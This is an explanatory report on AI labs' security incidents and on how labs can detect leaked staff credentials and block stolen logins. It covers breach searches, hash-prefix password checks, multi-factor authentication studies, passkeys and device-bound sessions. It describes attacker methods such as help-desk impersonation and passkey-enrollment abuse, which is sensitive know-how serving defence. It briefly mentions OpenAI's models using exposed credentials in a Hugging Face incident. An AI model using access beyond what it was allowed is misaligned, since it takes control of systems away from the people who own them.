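凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), the fullest summary of the incident, reports that Cathedral, an AI startup founded by former DOGE staff, says it broke into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours. According to Anthropic, the systems held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts. Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or the model weights. Anthropic informed federal officials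 and switched off the faulty software until the suppliers repaired it.

An Anthropic spokesperson told the Post that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The company has no evidence that anyone else used the flaws. Infobae points out that Cathedral still had time to reach salaries and transcripts. Same-day detection is much better than the two weeks in the Mythos case, but a spy who wanted one strategy document would need less than a day to get it.

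#### The dispute over severity and rules

In its draft, Cathedral called the findings a wake-up call for every company in America and said there was a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences around the country's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. It also accused the startup of not fully following the programme's rules and of not disclosing everything it had done inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

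Both companies have a financial interest in how serious the incident appears. Cathedral sells AI security tools to the US government and had raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, so a frightening report is good advertising. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, and would rather investors saw the incident as minor.

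Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post. He thought the researchers had found something big. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems is hard for everyone, but that Anthropic could have done much better.

Much of the disagreement about severity depends on what the Slack messages contained. Anthropic judges the incident by what stayed safe, above all the weights and the code. But lab staff also discuss unpublished methods in chat, and the 2023 hacker got technical details from OpenAI this way. Anthropic's description is too mild if the messages that Cathedral reached contained ideas of that kind, and Cathedral's is too alarming if they covered routine matters such as meeting times. Neither company has an interest in publishing the messages. The argument about rules is even harder for outsiders to judge, because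 settling it would require Anthropic's logs and Cathedral's full record of its work.

Cathedral apparently did not need an employee's login, because the flaws were in the suppliers' software. As with Salesloft Drift, anyone who takes over an outside application also gets its permission to read the company's data. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, told TechRadar that a company can be no more secure than the weakest supplier it connects to. A weak supplier can let attackers in, and the company can't repair that supplier's code, but it can limit the damage by restricting what each application may read. A sales tool, for example, has no obvious need to read conversations about unreleased models.

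### How the routes compare

| Case | Way in | What outsiders reached | Who noticed | Control that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Unknown | Staff discussions of AI designs | Not public | Unknown |
| Mythos, April 2026 | A contractor's own login and a guessed address | Use of a restricted model | Apparently journalists | Permission for each model, account by account |
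| TanStack, May 2026 | Malware in a software package | Code repositories and the credentials in them | OpenAI | A delay before installing new packages |
| Hacktron, July 2026 | Flaws in a public forum and in single sign-on | Employee accounts and an internal repository | The researchers | Separating the forum login from staff tools |
| Cathedral, October 2026 | Flaws in outside business software | HR, sales and IT data, and Slack messages | Anthropic, in part | Narrower permissions for outside applications |

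In the four cases with a known route, the outsiders started with something the lab had not built or did not fully control, such as a contractor's worker or another company's software. Infobae argues that every AI lab is really two companies, one that builds models under tight security and another that pays salaries and chats on Slack with the same tools as any ordinary business. This description fits Cathedral's entry well but the others less well, since Hacktron and the TanStack malware both got into code repositories, and the Mythos group used the model that Anthropic was trying to restrict.

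No public case shows an outsider getting into an AI lab's systems with a reused leaked password. The 2023 intrusion could have happened that way, but no published evidence suggests it did. The closest documented case is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models used exposed credentials, but those credentials did not belong to a lab's staff accounts.

Five cases are too few to show that labs have solved the problem. Verizon's figure of 13 per cent for breaches that began with stolen or guessed credentials excludes misuse by insiders, so the Mythos case doesn't count towards it, and the route in the 2023 case is unknown. If labs were no better protected than the organisations Verizon studied, there would still be about a two-in-three chance (0.87^3) that none of the other three cases began with stolen or guessed credentials.

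The public cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Two come from researchers who make their names by finding new flaws, and they would have had less reason to publish a case about an old password that still worked. A thief with a valid password sets off fewer alarms than malware does, so the lab may never learn of the theft. Even when a lab finds out, the public may not. OpenAI's staff knew about the 2023 hacker for more than a year before anyone outside did.

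## How can a lab find out that its staff's logins have leaked?

Staff logins usually leak outside the lab's own systems, so the lab has to search the collections of leaked logins that thieves use, or pay someone to do it. Every method misses some leaks, and most also raise alerts about logins that stopped working years ago.

### Searching breach records by email domain

Have I Been Pwned is a website that gathers data from breached services and lets people search it for their email addresses. An organisation can search for every address at its domain, the part after the @ sign. According to Have I Been Pwned's *API Documentation*, the organisation must first prove that it controls the domain, for example by adding a code to the domain's public settings or by clicking a link sent to an address such as "security" at that domain. Without this check, anyone could get a list of a company's staff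 and the sites they had joined.

The search returns each address that appears in the site's collection of 1,006 breaches, with the names of the breaches it appeared in. Domain owners also see breaches that the site hides from the public as sensitive, so an employer may learn that someone used a work address on a dating site. A script can check which breach the site added most recently and repeat the search only when a new one appears.

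A match on Have I Been Pwned shows that an employee's address was in a breach, but not that the password still works. Some breaches never included passwords, and the security team can set those aside because the site lists what each breach exposed. The data can also reach the site long after the theft, according to the site itself.

The biggest gap in a search of the lab's domain is accounts registered with personal email addresses. If an employee joined a hobby forum with a Gmail address and reused a work password there, the search will not find that login. Searching for personal addresses would find more of these cases but raises legal and privacy questions.

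### Searching infostealer records

Have I Been Pwned also holds data from infostealer records. In *Experimenting with Stealer Logs in Have I Been Pwned*, Troy Hunt, who runs the site, described how it began to let organisations search this data. For each email address, the site lists the websites where malware captured a login. No search returns passwords.

A lab can search for logins stolen by malware using its email domain or its website's domain. A search by email domain shows which outside services, such as a cloud provider or a payroll site, its staff were logging in to when malware copied their details. A search by website domain shows everyone whose details malware captured on the lab's own pages, including contractors who sign in with their own employer's email address, whom the email search would miss. For either search, the lab has to prove that it controls the domain. It probably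 can't do this if its login page is on its login provider's domain, in which case the website search won't help.

Have I Been Pwned's *What stealer log information can I access* explains that cheaper subscriptions show only that an address appeared in infostealer data, not which websites the captured logins were for. The website matters because a captured login to the lab's code repository calls for a very different response from one to a film-streaming site.

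One batch that Hunt loaded had 23 billion rows but only 493 million distinct pairs of website and email address. Each pair appeared about 47 times on average, which is a reason to be sceptical of the totals that sellers advertise. The batch also contained 244 million passwords that were new to the site, so its earlier collection had been missing a great deal.

Commercial feeds cost more and may give more detail. Hudson Rock's *Domain Search*, part of the instructions for one such feed, describes a search that lists infected computers holding at least one login for the company's domain, most recent infections first. Grouping the results by computer helps the security team find the machine it needs to clean. SpyCloud also collects session tokens, which breach searches do not cover.

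Feeds of leaked logins are much better at finding leaks that matter to ordinary criminals than leaks that matter to a foreign intelligence service. Criminals who sell logins in bulk want buyers to find them, so feed vendors can collect from them fairly easily. A spy who infects one researcher's laptop to get into one lab has no reason to sell or publish anything that a vendor could collect. Vendors can't tell customers how many leaks they miss, because they can count only the ones they collect.

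### Checking passwords against known leaks

As well as searching for a staff member's leaked details, a lab can check whether a password itself has leaked. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its SP 800-63B-4 guidelines on digital identity, requires organisations that follow it to compare every new password with a list of common, expected or compromised ones. If the password is on the list, the user must choose another and the organisation must explain why. The check also catches leaked passwords that staff reuse from personal accounts, such as a hobby forum login, because it doesn't depend on which email address the password was used with.

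NIST requires a password to be checked against known leaked passwords only when someone sets or changes it, so the check will miss a password that was set in January and leaked in March. NIST also forbids routine password changes every few months, though it requires a change when there is evidence of compromise. Ending routine changes was sensible, but a leaked password can now keep working indefinitely unless somebody looks for that evidence.

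A lab can close this gap by checking each password when the employee types it to log in. It can also compare the passwords it already stores with leaked ones. Have I Been Pwned offers its whole collection of leaked passwords for download as hashes, including in the format Microsoft's Active Directory uses. A security team can make the comparison without learning anyone's password or sending anything outside the company, and can repeat it whenever the collection grows.

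A lab worried about credential stuffing should use the longest list of leaked passwords it can get. An attacker with a record of a particular employee's leaked password needs only one guess, and that password may be too obscure for a short list. NIST thinks very large lists add little, because a login page already blocks an attacker after a limited number of wrong guesses, so the list needs to cover only the passwords an attacker would try first. This is right when the attacker is a stranger guessing blindly.

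Longer lists of leaked logins bring more false alarms. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) argued that a service should warn people only if their exact username and password leaked together. Otherwise it will warn some people because a stranger chose the same password, and people will learn to ignore the warnings. *Might I Get Pwned* (Pal, Islam and colleagues, 2021) put false alarms at 29 per cent for checks on the password alone and 36 per cent for the username alone.

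The argument for limiting warnings is stronger for the public than for a lab's staff. Someone with 100 accounts has good reason to want few warnings, but an employee with one work password loses a few minutes by changing it. A password that many strangers also use is a poor choice anyway.

### How the hash-prefix method works

To check whether staff passwords have leaked, a lab can send Have I Been Pwned only a small part of each password's hash. Sending the passwords themselves would create a collection that thieves want.

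Suppose an employee chooses the word "password". The lab's login system computes its SHA-1 hash, which is 40 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and letters A to F) beginning 5BAA61E4, and sends the first five, 5BAA6, to the service. The service replies with the remaining 35 characters of every leaked password's hash that begins with those five, along with the number of times each password appeared in the data. The login system finds its own remaining 35 characters in the reply, so the password has leaked. The check does not reveal to the service which password the system was looking for or whether it found a match.

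Five hexadecimal characters allow 16^5, or 1,048,576, combinations. The function spreads passwords almost evenly among them, so a collection of a billion leaked passwords would have about 950 in each group. Have I Been Pwned reports that a typical reply has about 800 entries. Someone watching the encrypted connection might be able to work out the group from the reply's length, so the service can add fake entries to give every reply between 800 and 1,000.

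The system should send the prefix only after the employee has finished typing. If it sent one after every keystroke, the service would receive a prefix for the first character, another for the first two, and so on, and could reconstruct the password one character at a time.

### What the prefix still reveals

A group of 950 passwords offers less protection than its size suggests, because people choose some passwords more often than others. If one password in the group is popular and the rest are obscure, an attacker who sees the prefix will try the popular one first.

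Li, Pal and colleagues (2019), in *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials*, measured how much the prefix would help an attacker who controls the checking service, knows the username behind each request, and tries to log in to that person's account elsewhere. The prefix lets this attacker skip every guess that belongs to another group. The team proved that an attacker with the prefix does no better than one without it who gets 1,048,576 times as many guesses, so ten guesses with the prefix could be as effective as up to about ten million without it.

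The team then simulated the attack on real leaked passwords. Among people with no earlier leak under their own username, the attacker's first guess was right 32.9 per cent of the time with the prefix and 0.7 per cent without it. Within 1,000 guesses, the attacker found 71 per cent of passwords with the prefix and 5.8 per cent without it.

These figures describe a bad case, because a company's login server sends requests for all its staff and the service may be unable to tell which person each request is for. The attack also depends on people choosing guessable passwords. A random 16-character password from a password manager has about 105 bits of randomness, and the prefix reveals only 20 of them, which leaves far too many possibilities to guess. Still, a lab that expects attention from foreign governments should assume that someone may be watching the service it uses. Using the downloaded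 list avoids the problem, but the lab has to keep it up to date.

Li and colleagues compared several ways of sorting leaked passwords into groups. The last column covers people with no earlier leak and gives the share of their passwords that the attacker found within 1,000 guesses.

| What decides the group | Data per check | Found within 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No check at all | None | 5.8% |
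| Hash of the password (Have I Been Pwned) | 32 KB | 71.1% |
| Hash of the username and password together (Google, 2019) | 1,066 KB | 59.7% |
| Hash of the password, with popular passwords copied into many groups | 558 KB | 8.0% |
| Hash of the username only | 1,066 KB | 5.8% |

Copying popular passwords into many groups makes each group less revealing, because the most likely guesses are then the same whichever group the attacker sees. Choosing the group by username alone reveals nothing about the password, if the two are unrelated. It reveals slightly more about who is asking, but this matters little for a lab whose staff list is already partly public. It works only if the service stores usernames with the leaked passwords. Have I Been Pwned leaves usernames out of its password collection so that anyone who stole the collection could not use it for credential stuffing.

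### Private set intersection

Have I Been Pwned sends back hashes that a determined client could crack. This does little harm because its password collection is already public, but a service holding data that criminals don't yet have needs to protect that data as well as the client's. It can use private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items their lists share without revealing the rest to each other.

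Google's version relies on a kind of arithmetic in which someone who sees a value raised to a secret power cannot practically recover the original value without knowing the power. H is the hash of a username and password, a is a secret number that the employee's device picks, and b is the service's secret number.

1. The service computes H^b for every leaked username and password in its collection, and sorts the results into 65,536 groups.
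2. The device computes H^a for the employee's own login and sends it with the number of the group to search.
3. The service raises what it received to the power b, which gives H^ab, and returns this with all the values in the group.
4. The device removes its own secret by raising H^ab to the power 1/a. This leaves H^b, which it looks for in the group.

The service receives only H^a, which it can't read, and never receives the result. The device receives thousands of other people's leaked logins, but without b it can't read them or test guesses against them offline. It can only check one guess at a time through the service. Google also used a deliberately slow hash function to make mass guessing harder.

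The original version computed the group number from the username and password together, so the number leaked some information about the password, as the 59.7 per cent in the table shows. Thomas and colleagues also described the version that uses only the username, which Google had adopted by the time of Pal and colleagues' paper. With about 3.9 billion internet users, each group would contain roughly 60,000 usernames.

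With this protection, a typical check took 8.5 seconds in 2019, about half of it spent on hashing, though the user could keep working in the meantime. Google's team put the price at $0.19 per 1,000 checks, or about $85,500 a year for 500,000 users. At that rate a lab with 3,000 staff would pay around $500 a year, so price is no reason to choose the less private method.

### Catching near-copies

When a website rejects a password, many people add a digit to the end and try again. The new password has a different hash, so a check for exact matches finds nothing, but an attacker who has the old password will think of the same change. Pal and colleagues cited earlier work in which simulated attackers, working from leaked passwords, needed at most 1,000 guesses to get into 16 per cent of the accounts that had appeared in a breach, even though an exact-match service protected those accounts.

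The service Might I Get Pwned adds likely variations of each leaked password to its collection. The user's device can also generate variations of the current password and check those. In simulation, using ten variations from the service and ten from the device reduced the success rate of a 1,000-guess attack by 94 per cent. Cloudflare, a company that sits between many websites and their visitors, added the system to its firewall product, which checks passwords as people log in and notifies the website of a match. There is no comparable figure for how many real break-ins it has prevented.

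Storing near-copies also makes the service easier to abuse. An attacker can submit guesses to find out someone's leaked password, and a reply of "similar" shows that a guess is close. In another simulation, Pal and colleagues found that 1,000 guesses recovered 6.6 per cent of leaked passwords from an exact-match service and 17.2 per cent from one that stored 100 variations of each. Removing the 10,000 most common passwords and their variations from the collection reduced the 17.2 per cent to 4.9 per cent. The software can warn people about those common passwords without consulting the service.

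### Alerts from the login service

Many companies rent their login system from a large supplier, which can check for leaked logins. Microsoft gathers stolen logins from criminal forums, public websites where thieves post them, police forces and its own investigators. Several times a day, it compares new finds with its business customers' current password hashes. It raises an alert only if the leaked password is the one the employee uses now, so it should produce far fewer false alarms than a domain search. The customer can set the system to require a new password automatically.

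Microsoft's check is probably the most useful one for the least work, but a lab could easily overestimate what it covers. Microsoft deletes stolen logins shortly after processing them, so a lab that switches the feature on today won't be warned about a password that leaked in 2020 and still works. Thieves used old passwords like this to get into the accounts of some Snowflake customers. Comparing staff passwords once with the downloadable list would fill much of that gap. Companies that keep their own password system alongside Microsoft's must also copy their password hashes to Microsoft for its check to work.

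Guest accounts are another gap. When a contractor signs in to the lab's systems with an account from their own employer, Microsoft assesses the risk in the employer's directory, so the lab's administrators don't see the contractor in their list of risky users and can't force a password change. They can block risky guests until the guest's employer has dealt with the problem. Microsoft explains how to exempt guests from such blocks, but a lab that relies on contractors to evaluate its models should probably leave the blocks on.

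Comparing passwords also can't find stolen session tokens. Microsoft lists separate detections for leaked credentials, unusual tokens, and fake login pages that relay a victim's login. An unusual token shows up when someone uses it, and by then the thief may already be inside.

### Scanning public code for keys

Access keys often follow a fixed pattern, such as a standard opening followed by a long random string, so software can search public code for them. GitGuardian, a security company, continuously scans GitHub and similar sites and automatically alerts the people whose keys it finds. Scanners are less reliable at finding keys without a recognisable pattern, and they can't see private repositories unless the owner gives them access.

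A lab should look for leaked logins beyond its own public repositories, because employees also publish code from personal accounts. The lab may not know about all of those accounts, but it can search for its own key formats and the names of its internal servers wherever they appear.

### When the alert reaches the wrong person

Finding a leak helps only if someone acts on it. In 2019, Google's team tested whether people would by releasing a Chrome extension that checked each login against 4 billion leaked ones and showed a warning if it found a match. Between 5 February and 4 March, 667,716 people installed it, and it checked 21.2 million logins.

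About 316,500 of those logins, or 1.5 per cent, used a leaked username and password. The true share was probably higher, because the extension counted a leaked login only once but a safe one every time it was used. People who install a security extension in its first month are also likely to be more careful than average. The rate ranged from 0.2 per cent for government sites to 6.3 per cent for entertainment sites.

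Users changed their passwords after 26 per cent of the warnings and dismissed another 26 per cent. For the rest, the extension recorded neither response, though some of those users may have changed their passwords after the four weeks ended. Of the new passwords, 94 per cent were at least as strong as the old ones.

The imaginary lab of 3,000 staff had about 120 live leaked passwords. If it only sent warnings and its staff behaved like Google's volunteers, they would change 31 of those passwords and the other 89 would still work. Employees might take a message from their security team more seriously, but a lab doesn't need to rely on that, because it owns the accounts and can refuse a login until the employee chooses a new password.

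A leaked key can stay active when only the employee gets the warning, as happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, a member of xAI's technical staff had published a private access key in a GitHub repository. GitGuardian's scanner found it and alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later.

Anyone who found the key could use xAI's models as if they were that employee. GitGuardian counted at least 60 private or specially trained models that the key could reach, including an unreleased version of xAI's chatbot Grok. Some appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla, two of Musk's other companies. The key let its holder query the models, but the report contains no sign that it gave access to their weights. There is no public evidence that anyone misused the key, but xAI did not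 comment, so this is only weak evidence that nobody did.

Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys brought the case to light when he found the key and wrote about it on LinkedIn. GitGuardian then contacted xAI's security team directly. The team told it to submit a report through the company's bug bounty programme, and a few hours later the repository disappeared from GitHub. Caturegli's public post may have sped up the response. Even so, the problem had lasted two months while one employee had the alert, and it ended within hours of the security team receiving it.

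Nobody has explained why the employee did not act. The email may have gone to an address they rarely read. They may have taken it for phishing, since companies train staff to distrust unexpected messages about their accounts, or been afraid to admit the mistake. Better training alone can't rule out any of these, so alerts about a lab's keys need to go to its security team as well as to the person who leaked them.

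xAI was in a particularly good position to arrange this, because it had issued the key itself. A company that issues keys can ask a scanning service to report any that turn up in public, and cancel them automatically. GitHub offers issuers such an arrangement. The report does not establish whether xAI cancelled the key or only removed the repository, which would have left the key working for anyone who had already copied it.

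KrebsOnSecurity later reported another such leak, in which Marko Elez, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, published a key that gave access to more than four dozen xAI models.

### What to do once a leak turns up

The security team first has to confirm that the leak is real and still matters by checking whether the account exists, whether the leaked password is current, and when and how it leaked. The team can check the password by comparing hashes, without trying it on a live system. Attic Security, a small vendor, advises its customers to make sure a credential no longer works before they dismiss an alert, and to record why they dismissed it so that they can judge a repeat alert against that reason. An infostealer record calls for a full response even if the password has since changed, because the malware probably took session tokens too. If the account belongs to an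 administrator, the team should disable it before investigating.

If the login may still work, the employee needs a new password. Microsoft lets administrators reset passwords or disable accounts one at a time or in bulk. The new password should not closely resemble the old one. If malware caused the leak, the employee should set the new password on a different computer, because the malware may still be running and could copy it.

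The team then ends every open session, since a stolen token can keep working after a password change. It must do this in both the login service and the applications behind it, because some applications issue their own tokens after single sign-on and keep accepting them after the main session has ended.

The team next replaces the access keys that the thief could have reached, including any in files on the infected computer or in code repositories that the account could read. It issues new keys, switches over the programs that use them, and cancels the old ones. If someone is already using a stolen key, it makes sense to cancel it at once, even though some programs will stop. That choice can be painful, as it was for OpenAI with its Mac certificate in May 2026.

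The team should take the infected computer off the network as soon as they identify it, but cleaning it can wait until an investigator has copied anything that helps to date the infection. Wiping the machine and reinstalling its software is safer than relying on an antivirus scan, because many of the infected devices in SpyCloud's data had antivirus software. The lab can't insist on wiping an employee's home computer, but it can stop that computer from connecting to its systems.

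Finally, the team reviews what the account did. It should start from the likely date of the theft, because the thief may have had access for weeks before anyone raised an alert. The team should check for downloads and for changes that would let the thief back in after a reset, such as a new phone registered for the second login factor, a new access key, or a rule that forwards the employee's email to an outside address.

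A lab can review its logs by hand after each leak at the rate Verizon reported for larger organisations, about 20 leak events a year. The review can only go back as far as the lab keeps its logs. With 90 days of logs, xAI could have reviewed the whole period between GitGuardian's first alert and its call to xAI's security team. A company that discovered in 2024 that a password had leaked in 2020 would need four years of logs.

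## What stops a stolen login from working?

Scanning for leaks reveals a theft only after it has happened, and it will miss some thefts. A lab can also set up its logins so that a stolen one gives no access. This takes several measures, because a thief can steal a password, trick an employee into typing a code into a fake page, or copy a session token after the employee has logged in.

### A second factor

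*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how well different second proofs of identity stopped real attempts to hijack Google accounts between February and May 2018. When a login looked suspicious, Google asked for further proof, and Google researchers counted how often the hijacker failed to give it. The sample had 300,000 attempts by automated programs, about 51,000 by phishers and 453 by attackers targeting particular people.

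| Extra proof | Programs blocked | Phishers blocked | Targeted attackers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the place of the last login | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% | Too few cases |
| Tapping "yes" on a phone prompt | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Hardware security key | 100% | 100% | 2 attempts, both blocked |

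The last column matters most to an AI lab because attackers have reason to target its staff individually. Google's *New research* (2019), a blog post about the study, described gangs that offered to break into a chosen account for about $750 and kept trying for a month or more.

Phone prompts probably did better than text messages, which show only a code, because a prompt shows the location and type of device behind the login, so the account holder may notice something is wrong. A thief can also receive texted codes directly by persuading a mobile network to move the victim's number to another phone.

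The perfect score for hardware keys is weaker evidence than it looks. Against phishing, its margin of error is 28 points, which implies only about ten cases. The perfect scores against automated programs also slightly overstate the protection, since some programs only test whether a password works and never attempt the next step. All the accounts were personal, and the attacks are now eight years old.

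In a Microsoft study of work accounts, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Burt and colleagues had specialists manually review a sample of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022, then scaled up the results to all of Microsoft's business customers. They estimated that attackers got into 1.0071 per cent of accounts without multi-factor authentication and 0.0079 per cent of accounts with it, a 99.22 per cent reduction in risk. They also report that over 99.99 per cent of protected accounts stayed safe, but this figure is less useful because nearly 99 per cent of unprotected accounts did too.

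The team then looked at accounts whose passwords had definitely leaked. Attackers had tried to enter 7,861 of these accounts that had a second factor, and the second factor failed 1.44 per cent of the time. The failure rate was 1.66 per cent for text messages and just under 1 per cent for Microsoft's own app.

The study did not randomly assign accounts to use a second factor. Organisations that switch it on are probably more careful in other ways, which would make the 99.22 per cent figure too high. The reviewers may also have missed intruders who behaved like the account's owner. The comparison within leaked accounts is more convincing because every account in it faced an actual attempt. But Microsoft makes the product it tested, and the paper gives no results for passkeys or hardware keys.

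The imaginary lab of 3,000 staff had about 120 leaked passwords that still worked, two or three of them on accounts with no second factor. If attackers tried the other 118 and the second factor failed as often as it did for Microsoft's customers, they would get into about 1.7 more accounts on average, with about an 82 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9856^118). An ordinary second factor greatly improves security for Microsoft's customers as a whole, but a lab that must prevent every intrusion needs something better.

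Phishing has since become a more common way in. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that it began 23 per cent of the intrusions Microsoft investigated in the year to June 2026, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Part of that rise may reflect a change in how Microsoft classified attacks. The share it attributed to other social engineering fell from 15 to 7 per cent over the same period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*. Phishing and other social engineering together rose from 22 to 30 per cent.

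Microsoft (2026) also described a campaign, running since May, in which an ordinary second factor did little to stop attackers once the employee cooperated. Someone claiming to be from the IT help desk calls an employee's personal phone and says that a login setting needs updating urgently. The caller sends a link to a fake login page, which relays everything to the real one. In one case the attacker passed the second-factor check a minute after starting to log in, listed the employee's applications a minute later, and was going through the company's shared documents by the eleventh minute.

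A phone prompt is no safer here, because the employee believes they are logging in and expects the prompt. In a variant, the caller gives the employee a code to type into Microsoft's real login page. Typing it authorises a program on the attacker's computer. Checking the web address doesn't reveal the attack, because the page is genuine.

### Passkeys and hardware keys

Passkeys replace the passwords and codes that fake login pages collect. When an employee registers a passkey, their device creates two linked numbers, called keys, for that site alone. The private key stays on the device or in the account that syncs the employee's passkeys. The site stores the public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) describes what happens at each login.

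1. The site sends the browser a challenge, which is random data it has just generated.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the employee's device, with the address of the site it is connected to.
3. The device looks for a passkey registered to that address, and the employee unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN.
4. The device signs the challenge with the private key, and the browser returns the signature.
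5. The site checks the signature against the public key it holds and starts the session.

The attackers in Microsoft's campaign put the victim's company name in front of a domain they owned, such as add-passkey.com. An employee might believe that address, but the device has no passkey for it, so it can't sign the login request. Passkeys also don't involve a code that an employee could be tricked into reading out over the phone. A thief who steals the site's database gets only public keys, so passkeys don't turn up in lists of leaked passwords.

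This protects better than teaching staff to spot suspicious emails. The login companies Yubico and Okta showed 1,890 technology and security professionals two emails about an employee handbook, one written by a person and one by AI, and asked which was which. Only 36 per cent correctly picked the human one, according to Help Net Security's *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (2026). Telling AI from human writing is a slightly different skill from spotting a fraud, but the result gives little reason to rely on careful reading.

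Berladskyy and Aßmuth rated how hard each of the known attacks on passkeys would be. Attacks on the passkey itself require malware on the victim's device, access to that device, or an attacker within Bluetooth range. The two attacks they rated easy use the victim's password instead. In one, a fake page claims that passkeys aren't working and asks for the password. In the other, a thief logs in with a phished password and registers their own passkey, which keeps working after the victim changes the password.

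Both easy attacks depend on the account still accepting a password, so a lab that issues passkeys but leaves password login on gains much less than it might think. Many companies are in that position or worse. In the Yubico and Okta survey, 87 per cent of respondents were familiar with passkeys, but a username and password was still the most common way to sign in to work (43 per cent). Yubico sells hardware keys, so it has an interest in the finding, and it's unclear from the survey how many of those people also use a second factor.

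#### Who can add a key, and who can reset one

Once a company uses passkeys, attackers may target the process for adding them. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes callers who persuade employees that they need to register a new passkey. The caller guides the employee through an imitation of Microsoft's process while registering a passkey on the employee's real account. The excuse was plausible because Microsoft had just begun letting companies prompt their staff to register passkeys. *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* (Townsend, 2026) reported in August that a phishing kit can now add a passkey to a victim's account, and that this passkey still works after the password is changed and all sessions are ended.

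Microsoft advises requiring login methods that resist phishing, restricting who can register new ones, and blocking logins by typed code where nobody needs them, according to Biometric Update's *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises*. A lab could accept a new passkey only from a company laptop where the employee has already logged in with an existing one. SC Media quotes a recommendation to check which passkeys are registered on powerful accounts. This is quick and would catch a thief who got in earlier and added one.

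Staff also lose their hardware keys, and the lab needs a way to let them back in. In one of Google's experiments, 38 per cent of users did not have their phone to hand when asked for it. If a convincing caller can get the help desk to reset a login, the account is only as secure as the help desk's questions. Microsoft notes that AI has removed the clues that used to give impostors away, such as a bad forged ID, an accent or clumsy writing. Giving everyone two keys makes resets rarer. When a reset is still needed, a lab can ask the employee to come to an office, or have a manager who knows them confirm the request through a separate channel. These checks are slow, and someone travelling may lose a day's work.

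#### Synchronised passkeys and infected computers

Many passkeys are copied between a person's devices through an account with Google, Apple or a password manager. This is convenient but gives malware more targets. In *Pass the Passkey*, research for the security company Palo Alto Networks, Olshtein (2026) found weaknesses in how Google's synchronised passkeys work on Windows. According to @IT's *パスキー万能説破れる？* (2026), a Japanese summary, malware with ordinary user rights could in some cases log in without the owner's fingerprint or PIN, because certain sites asked for that check but did not confirm it had happened. In the most serious version, the attacker obtains the master key that protects all of a person's synchronised passkeys. Google had no way to replace that key, so setting the device up again did not solve the problem.

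All of this requires an infected computer, and the researchers still consider passkeys far better than passwords. But the risk is a reason to give hardware keys to staff who can reach model weights or administer accounts. A hardware key signs internally and its private key never leaves the device, so malware can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

### Only company-managed devices

A lab can refuse any login that doesn't come from a computer it manages. The lab's management software installs a certificate or key on each company laptop, and the login service requires proof that the laptop holds it before starting a session. Checking only what the browser reports about itself is much weaker, because a thief can fake that report.

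Allowing logins only from managed devices blocks a stranger with a leaked password. It also blocks most relayed logins, because the computer that connects to the real site belongs to the attacker. In the case Microsoft timed, the login came from an unmanaged device, so a strict rule would have stopped it in the first minute, even though the employee had completed the second factor. If staff can't open work systems from a home computer, malware there has no work session to copy.

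The rule does not stop malware on a managed laptop. The TanStack malware infected two OpenAI devices, both of them employees' work machines. The rule is also inconvenient, and in practice the exceptions made to it weaken it. Staff want email on their phones, contractors have their own laptops, and executives ask for special treatment. Attackers posing as the help desk call employees on their personal phones, and Microsoft found that the employee's memory of the call is sometimes the only evidence of how the break-in began.

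### Sessions that expire

Passkeys and device checks happen at login, so a session token copied afterwards gets past both. Ending sessions after a few hours makes a copied token less useful, particularly in the infostealer trade, where days or weeks may pass before a buyer uses one. In another campaign that Microsoft investigated, the intruders lost access when the stolen tokens expired, though on some accounts they had already changed the password and second factor to keep access.

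Short sessions help much less against an attacker who is ready to act immediately. The attackers in the timed case needed under an hour to list the company's applications and search its files, so a one-hour limit would barely have hindered them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that AI has cut this stage of an attack from days to minutes. Very short sessions also make people log in so often that they stop paying attention, though this matters less with passkeys, because a careless passkey login can't give anything away to a fake page.

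### Sessions tied to one device

A better approach is to make the token useless on any other machine. Google does this with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC). Once malware is running on a computer, no software can reliably stop it from reading the browser's cookies (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*). DBSC is therefore designed on the assumption that the thief will get the cookie, and it relies on a chip inside the computer for protection.

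1. When the employee logs in, the browser has the computer's security chip create a pair of keys. The chip will not release the private key, even to the browser.
2. The browser sends the public key to the site, which links it to this session.
3. The site issues a cookie that lasts only a short time.
4. Before the cookie runs out, the browser uses the chip to prove that it still has the private key, and the site issues a fresh cookie.

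A thief who copies the cookie can use it until it expires, but can't renew it from another computer. The employee doesn't notice the renewals, because the browser does them in the background. Google says session theft has fallen significantly where it uses DBSC, but gives no figure.

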